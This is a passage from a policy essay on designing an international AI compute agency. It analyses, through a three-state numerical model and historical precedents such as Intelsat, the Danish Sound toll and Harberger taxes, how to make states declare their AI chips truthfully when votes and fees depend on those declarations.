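Financial penalties are less reliable, because the agency can't force a government to pay. It can charge the unpaid fees with interest and deduct them from anything it owes the state. For serious violations, Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and visa bans. These depend on other governments' willingness to impose them, as would a halt to chip sales. If a penalty is very heavy, members may not dare to apply it when the evidence leaves any doubt.

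Many wrong declarations will be mistakes. A ministry might discover after filing that it had missed 2,000 chips at a university. If correcting the figure brings the same penalty as being caught, the ministry has a good reason to keep quiet. The agency could let states correct errors without penalty as long as they pay any fees they owe.

The deadline for correcting a declaration without penalty has to fall before the state learns of an inspection. Otherwise a state could hide its chips, wait for a notice and then correct its figure, and the expected penalty for hiding would be close to zero. Syria amended its declaration of chemical weapons many times after 2013, often after inspectors had asked questions, and for more than a decade the inspectors could not accept it as complete.

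States could also use corrections to gain votes just before an important decision. To prevent this, changes that disadvantage the state could take effect at once, while changes that benefit it wait for a check. A state that adds 2,000 chips to its declaration would start paying for them immediately but receive the extra votes only after inspectors had seen the chips. A state that removes 2,000 would lose the votes immediately but pay less only after inspectors had confirmed that the chips were gone.

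### When inspections reveal secrets

A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI concludes that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight. But outsiders may learn more than a government can accept. Harack and colleagues describe this tension between transparency and security as the central political problem for some AI agreements, because intelligence agencies and armed forces will use the same kind of hardware that outsiders would inspect. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

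Checking a declaration should be less intrusive than checking what the chips are doing. Inspectors have to know how many chips there are, which model they are and whether they work, and they can test the chips without seeing the owner's code or data. Krawec suggests submitting hardware lists to the agency in confidence, as states do with their nuclear declarations. The national total is harder to keep secret because, if votes are proportional to declared compute, anyone who knows how many votes a state has can estimate how much compute it declared.

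More inspections can make declarations less accurate. Suppose the agency doubles its visits to Large, which raises the burden of hiding a unit from 1.5 to 2.5. If the extra visits also expose more of Large's military work, the burden of declaring a unit might rise from 6 to 7.5. Large's net incentive then falls from −2 to −3.5. The burden of hiding was 0.5 too low to keep Large honest, and now it is 1 too low. The agency would do better to learn more from outside the buildings, through sales records and power lines, or to agree with Large in advance on what its inspectors may look at.

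## Comparing designs for truthful declaration

Besides checking declarations, a drafter can change what a state gains or loses by declaring, or get the figure from a source other than the state. The three-state example shows how much each change achieves. Large, Medium and Small have 60, 30 and 10 units and value a percentage point of the votes at 10. Declaring one more unit therefore brings them votes worth 4, 7 and 9 respectively, and obligations of 6 each. The cost of faking is 2 and the cost of hiding is 1.5, so Large understates and Small overstates.

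### One figure or two

The simplest design uses one figure for both votes and obligations, which changes the net incentive. In this example, no flat charge keeps all three states honest, but dividing a fixed budget of 900 in proportion to declared compute does. This depends on how much each government values votes. Large stays honest if it values a percentage point of the vote at about 5.3 to 14, but for Small the range is only 7.3 to 11.2. A small state with one urgent issue on the agenda could easily value a point above that range. The closest precedents are the American apportionment of seats and taxes and the tin producers' percentages, and in both cases the obligations turned out lighter than they looked.

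If the agency instead asks for two figures, one for votes and one for fees, nothing offsets a state's incentive to overstate the vote figure and understate the fee figure. Keeping all three states honest then requires the cost of faking compute to be at least 9 and the cost of hiding it to be at least 6, compared with 3 and 2 for a single figure with a flat charge of 6.

Separate figures work better if votes are based on payments, as in the fusion project ITER, because a state can't fake money it has handed over. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies a similar idea to AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches capable humans at nearly all intellectual work.) Members would invest in a joint project, and their votes would be based on their equity. If a compute agency allocated votes this way, no state would fake chips to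 gain votes, but all three states would want to hide chips from inspectors and fee collectors. The cost of hiding would still have to reach 6.

Members' votes can also stop matching their costs over time. World Bank votes follow ownership shares, which at first roughly matched members' contributions. Forethought quotes an assessment that some large shareholders, especially the United States, have influence out of proportion to their current costs.

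### Metered use and manufacturers' records

Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a global network of communications satellites, measured its members' use instead of asking them to declare it. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), a member's investment share equalled its percentage of all members' use. To measure use, Intelsat divided what it had charged the member over six months by the number of days those charges covered. A member charged $1.8 million for 180 days used $10,000 a day. If all members together used $200,000 a day, its share was 5%. Intelsat ignored members with fewer than 90 days of charges. Otherwise a member could have used the satellites heavily for one week and received a share based on that week alone.

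Members with larger shares contributed more capital, but Intelsat repaid it over time, with compensation close to market interest rates. Votes on its Board of Governors depended only on the part of a member's share that came from international traffic and some domestic links, such as those across the high seas. A member that used the satellites for ordinary domestic calls therefore contributed more capital without gaining votes.

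Members had little opportunity to lie, because Intelsat owned the satellites and sent the bills, but they could argue about what to count. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the first shares, in 1964, came from estimates of telephone traffic, because no Intelsat satellite was in service yet. The estimates included domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes.

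The treaty also let a member whose use had grown decline the larger share if others volunteered to take more. A compute agency could copy this rule so that Large could openly give up units instead of hiding them, but Large wouldn't want to. Hiding a unit lowers Large's share by only 0.4 of a percentage point, because the total shrinks too. Transferring the unit to Small would lower it by a full point, so Large would lose 10 to save 6 in obligations.

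No agency owns the world's AI chips, so an agency measuring their use would have to rely on meters run by others. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, points out that cloud providers already track use by the chip-hour. However, a company that runs its own chips produces no bills for that use, and it could make idle chips count fairly cheaply by running pointless calculations on them. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 and its cooling costs about $1,100 a year.

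Ownership records, which the agency could build by tracking chips from the factory, avoid that problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that future chips could help prove their location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. But each chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the reply from elsewhere.

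With good records, a false figure is so likely to fail that any of the three states would lose more than it gained by faking or hiding chips. They can misreport only chips missing from the records. But smuggling would then shift votes between states. If the records still listed 3 of Large's 60 units in Small, the agency would credit Large with 57 units and Small with 13, even if neither government had filed a false figure.

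### Making undeclared chips less useful

Hiding a chip is attractive partly because the state can keep using it. Suppose a year's use of one unit is worth 3, and the agency's members agree that nobody may run, sell or service an undeclared chip. Large then can't get spare parts for a hidden chip or rent it to foreign customers. If it loses half the chip's use as a result, the cost of hiding rises from 1.5 to 3. Large's net incentive to hide a chip is then −2, so it declares truthfully. Small still overstates, because the rule doesn't affect chips that don't exist.

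The permission should apply to individual serial numbers. If it covered a number of units instead, a state planning to expand could declare future chips early to secure the right to run them.

Coffee importers used a similar rule when they turned away sacks without a certificate. For AI, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let states use their chips only under supervision. Christoph proposes tradable permits for large training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute for such runs and adjust how many permits each developer needs according to an independent evaluation of its safeguards. A run that uses 100 units of compute might need permits for 80 if the safeguards were strong and 150 if they were weak. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

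Christoph warns that developers may split their work to stay below the threshold. The European carbon market, which inspired the proposal, issued too many permits at first, and their price crashed. Permission to run a chip is worth little if it is just as easy to get for undeclared chips. Neither published scheme was meant to balance votes against obligations. The figures for Large and Small come from the model.

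A ban on sales and repairs would most affect states that import their chips. If such a state lost the whole value of a hidden chip, its cost of hiding would rise to 4.5. But in the example, the state that wants to hide chips is a large holder, which may make and repair its own and so lose much less.

### Calling on declared compute

The agency could require each state to contribute a fixed share of its declared compute to joint work, such as safety research. A state could still declare chips it doesn't own and meet the requirement with the ones it does. If the agency calls on 10%, Small can declare 18 units and supply the required 1.8 from its 10 real ones. It loses a tenth of 3, or 0.3, for each declared unit, real or not, so the requirement works like any other obligation. Small's net incentive falls from 3 to 2.7, which is still too high, while Large's falls from −2 to −2.3, which makes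 it more inclined to hide chips.

Calling on the whole declared fleet for one day a year would work much better. If Small declared 18 units, the agency could set a calculation that 18 units would finish in 24 hours. Small's actual 10 units would need about 43 hours and miss the deadline. An honest state would lose less than 0.01 per unit in computing time. With a penalty of 3 for each missing unit, the cost of faking a unit would rise from 2 to 5. That would be enough to keep Small honest, but Large would still understate its compute.

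Some electricity markets similarly pay power stations to keep capacity available and penalise those that fail to deliver it when called. AI proposals don't seem to include such a call, so the case for it rests on the model.

To stop states from borrowing or renting chips for the day, all members should run the test at the same time, and inspectors should check some of the machines during the test. A day's interruption could cost a cloud company far more than a day's rent if its customers depended on continuous service. The agency could let companies test one building at a time, but that would make it easier for them to move chips between buildings.

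### A right to buy at the declared value

Danish kings charged a toll on ships passing through the Sound, the strait between the North Sea and the Baltic. *Øresundstolden og dens regnskaber 1497-1857* (Gøbel, 2010) dates a charge of 1% on the value of cargo to 1548. Captains could save money by declaring a low value, but the crown discouraged this by reserving the right to buy the cargo at the declared value. A captain with cargo worth 10,000 daler who declared 6,000 saved 40 daler in toll but stood to lose 4,000 if the crown bought it. The lie was worthwhile only if the chance of a purchase was below 1%.

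Denmark introduced a new cargo duty in 1567. According to the historian Hvidegaard, the king's income from the toll rose from 45,000 daler in 1566 to 132,500 in 1567, partly because traffic was growing. Denmark dropped the duty in 1568 under Spanish pressure and restored it in 1571. We can't tell from the increase how honest captains were, because a new duty would have raised revenue anyway.

Officials later charged most goods by quantity. Gøbel reproduces an entry from 1689 for a Dutch captain who paid one daler for each of his 82 lasts of wheat (a last was a measure of cargo). Captains declared a value only for goods that weren't on the official list. Because the charge per last was fixed, the crown needed to know how much wheat was on board, and a right to buy it at a declared price wouldn't have helped. Denmark had also agreed in 1645, after losing a war, to accept Dutch ships' papers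 without searching the ships. And the crown couldn't buy cargo that never reached its officials. *Sound Toll Registers Online*, by Veluwenkamp, Scheltjens and van der Woude, lists several other routes to the Baltic, including one overland and one by sea round northern Norway.

Harberger (1965), in *Issues of Tax Reform in Latin America*, proposed a similar rule for property taxes. Owners would declare the value of their property in a public record and would have to sell to anyone who offered, say, 20% more. He called the scheme self-enforcing and said it left no room for corruption, though he admitted that lawyers strongly objected to forced sales. The 20% premium lets owners understate somewhat. An owner who values a house at $100,000 can declare $83,334 without risking a loss, because a buyer would have to pay slightly more than $100,000.

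Posner and Weyl (2016), in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly*, revived the idea without the 20% margin, so owners would have to sell at exactly the value they declared. This can also lead owners to overstate, in the hope that a buyer will pay more than the property is worth to them. Declaring $1 more raises an owner's expected gain from a sale by $1 times the chance of a sale, and raises the tax by $1 times the tax rate. Owners are therefore honest when the annual tax rate equals the annual chance of a sale at the true value, for example when both are 5%. Posner and Weyl would set a lower rate where value depends on investments that outsiders can't observe, because owners invest less if someone may take the property at the declared price.

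Neither version works for a national stock of AI chips. Large could still hide its 5 units, because a declaration gives a quantity and nobody can buy a chip that isn't listed. Governments also wouldn't let a rival force them to sell strategic hardware. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

A much smaller version might help settle the conversion values of new chips. Suppose a state rates its new chip at 0.6 H100-equivalents to reduce its fees, when the true figure is 0.8. The agency could require the state to rent a few of these chips to other members at 0.6 times the price of an H100. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, members would pay $1.20 for computing worth $1.60. If the state instead rated the chip at 1.0 to gain votes, nobody would rent it, and the agency would have a reason to test it. This suggestion comes from the model and would suit commercial chips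 but not military ones.

### Letting rivals challenge a declaration

A treaty could let any member demand an inspection of another's declaration. This would make it harder to fake or hide compute if rivals noticed things the agency had missed. When Small declares 18 units instead of 10, Large loses votes worth about 44 and Medium about 22. If a challenger loses 10 when its challenge fails, Large should challenge when it thinks the chance that Small is lying is above about 19%, and Medium when it thinks the chance is above about 31%.

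Members need a reward for challenging a rival that hides compute, because the hiding raises their own vote shares. If Large declares 55 units instead of 60, Medium gains votes worth about 16 and Small gains votes worth about 5, and they would lose these gains by exposing Large. The agency could offer a reward of 20, which is 4 for each hidden unit. Small would then gain by challenging if it was more than about 40% sure that Large was hiding compute. Medium would have to be over 70% sure, because it has more votes to lose. The smaller rival is therefore easier to persuade, although it may be less able to find out how much compute Large has.

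Large might pay Small to keep quiet. In the example, Large gains only about 1.5 by hiding 5 units, so it couldn't profitably match a reward of 20. But it could offer trade or military protection, or agree not to challenge Small's fake units. The agency can make such deals riskier by letting every member challenge and by accepting evidence from companies and individuals. It should pay rewards only from the penalties it collects. Otherwise Large could hide chips, let Small find them and split the agency's money with Small. A failed challenge also shouldn't prevent a second one, or a state's ally could make a weak challenge to protect it from a serious one.

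Members could also use challenges to harass each other. If a challenge costs the accuser 10 but exposes military work whose secrecy is worth 40 to the accused, a hostile government may decide the challenge is worth paying for. The agency could limit each member to two challenges a year and allow inspectors to report only whether the disputed count was correct.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure of this kind, called a challenge inspection. Any member can request one at short notice, and the organisation's executive council can stop an abusive one by a three-quarters vote. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Perhaps the possibility deterred cheating, but governments may also have feared being wrong or being challenged in return. A compute agency therefore shouldn't assume that members will use the right. The rewards suggested here are based only on the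 model.

### Flatter vote formulas

An agency can also make each additional unit of compute bring fewer votes than the last. The IMF does this slightly in its quota formula by raising the result to the power of 0.95. Using the same power for votes in the three-state example would change the shares from 60%, 30% and 10% to 58.8%, 30.5% and 10.7%. Taking square roots has a much larger effect. An agency can also divide some of the votes equally, as the IMF and the World Bank do with about 5% of theirs. The table shows the vote shares and, in brackets, the value of the votes from one more declared unit.

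| Formula | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 60.0% (4.0) | 30.0% (7.0) | 10.0% (9.0) |
| Square root | 47.3% (2.1) | 33.4% (3.7) | 19.3% (7.8) |
| Half equal, half proportional | 46.7% (2.0) | 31.7% (3.5) | 21.7% (4.5) |

Basing votes on square roots reduces the gain for every state, but the gap between Large's and Small's gains grows from 5 to 5.7, so a single flat charge is even less able to keep all three states honest. If the burden stayed at 6, Small would become honest, but Medium would join Large in understating. Allies could also gain votes by spreading their chips among themselves. If Large transferred 20 units to Small on paper, their combined vote share would rise from 66.6% to 68.3%.

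Dividing half the votes equally gives similar vote shares but reduces the gap to 2.5. A flat burden of 3 then keeps all three states honest without better checks, but Large loses its majority. If only 35% of the votes are divided equally, Large keeps 50.7%, and a burden of 4 is barely enough. Dividing only 5% equally, as the IMF and the World Bank do, would make little difference.

With bands, an extra unit adds a vote only if it completes a band. Suppose every state gets one vote, plus another for each complete 20 units. The three states then have 4, 2 and 1 votes. Medium can drop to 20 units and Small to zero without losing a vote, and each gains 45. Large loses a vote if it hides even one unit, but hiding 20 saves it 90 and loses it votes worth about 71. Together, the three states would declare 60 of their 100 units to the agency. A state with 18 real units would instead be tempted to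 overstate, since declaring 2 fake units would gain it a whole vote.

A maximum vote share creates a similar problem. Intelsat limited each governor to 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. The cap was fairly safe because Intelsat metered use. If states declared their own figures, Large could report 27 units instead of 60 and still have 40% of the votes.

Averaging over several years reduces the gain from overstating just before an important decision, but the method of averaging matters when compute is growing quickly. If every state's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year makes up about 61% of a five-year total, so an extra unit declared this year still brings 61% of the votes it would bring without averaging. The agency could instead calculate each state's vote share for each year and average the five shares. The immediate gain for Large, Medium and Small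 would then fall to 0.8, 1.4 and 1.8. The rest would arrive over the next four years, during which inspectors might discover the lie and cancel the remaining gain. The agency should average obligations in the same way, because imposing the full burden at once would encourage states to understate. A state whose share was rising quickly would object, with some justification, that its votes reflected the past.

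### The designs side by side

In the last column, "published" means researchers have proposed the main mechanism for AI, though not necessarily as a way to balance votes and obligations. "Model" means the application to compute follows only from the truth condition.

| Design | Term it changes | Three-state result | Precedent | Main weakness | Basis for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One figure | Net incentive | All honest with a proportional charge | US seats and taxes, tin | States value votes differently | Model |
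| Separate figures | Removes the offset between votes and obligations | All hide if votes follow payments | ITER | Hiding becomes harder to deter | Published for votes by equity |
| Records or metered use | Costs of faking and hiding | All honest, except about unrecorded chips | Intelsat | Smuggling and private meters | Published |
| Only declared chips usable | Cost of hiding | Large honest, Small overstates | Coffee certificates | Large may make its own chips | Published for supervised use and permits |
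| Calls on declared compute | Obligations if partial, cost of faking if complete | Small honest after a full call, Large understates | Electricity capacity | Rented chips and interrupted service | Model |
| Right to buy | Cost of understating value | No change in hidden or fake units | Sound toll | Forced sale of strategic goods | Model |
| Challenges | Costs of faking and hiding | Rivals expose Small, but need a reward to expose Large | Chemical weapons | Collusion and harassment | Model |
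| Flatter votes | Value of extra votes | All honest with 35% equal votes and a burden of 4 | IMF basic votes | Steps, or a weaker position for Large | Model |

### A combined rule

Most designs that deter faking do little to deter hiding, so a drafter needs at least one design for each. Suppose the agency starts its register from manufacturers' records and lets states correct it. Only registered chips can be bought or serviced, which raises the cost of hiding to 3 for Large and 4.5 for the other two. A full test once a year raises the cost of faking to 5. The agency divides 20% of the votes equally and the rest in proportion to registered compute.

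With the original burden of 6, all three states would be honest, though Large only narrowly. But Large might not join. It would have 54.7% of the votes, worth 547, and obligations of 360, so membership would be worth 187 to it. If Large could get 300 by staying outside and dealing with other governments one at a time, it would refuse. Lowering the burden to 4 changes its decision:

| State | Vote share | Value of one more unit | Net incentive | Honest range | Value of membership |
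|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 54.7% | 3.2 | −0.8 | −3 to 5 | 547 − 240 = 307 |
| Medium | 30.7% | 5.6 | 1.6 | −4.5 to 5 | 307 − 120 = 187 |
| Small | 14.7% | 7.2 | 3.2 | −4.5 to 5 | 147 − 40 = 107 |

Large now gains slightly more by joining than by staying out, and none of the three gains by misreporting a single unit. The agency gives up a third of its fees and inspections to achieve this, so it has to rely more on records and the annual test.

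Large could still gain from a larger lie. If the agency decides everything by simple majority, Large can declare 48 units and keep just over half the votes. Hiding 12 units would save it 48 in obligations and lose it 36. An additional rule that automatically suspended all its votes for a year once the lie was found would remove this incentive if the chance of discovery was at least one in forty.

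The figure of 300 is the hardest to estimate. In the 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network without partners, but it joined Intelsat partly because it wanted influence in developing countries. According to Forethought, the first agreement quickly gave the United States favourable terms in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the later treaty limited its votes to 40%. A compute agency could likewise give Large a majority at first and set a date for reviewing the formula. Easy withdrawal may also persuade a powerful state to join. Forethought cites it as one reason Western powers accepted equal votes in the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization.

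If Large later left, though, the remaining states might declare less accurately. Medium and Small would have only 40 units in total, so each additional unit declared would move their vote shares much further. Declaring one more unit would be worth 15 to Small instead of 7.2, and its net incentive would rise to 11, far above the cost of faking. But an agency without Large might also decide less, and if that lowered the value of a percentage point of vote share from 10 to 4, both remaining states would declare truthfully. Intelsat recalculated its shares whenever a member joined or left, and a compute agency should also review its fees and penalties at those times.
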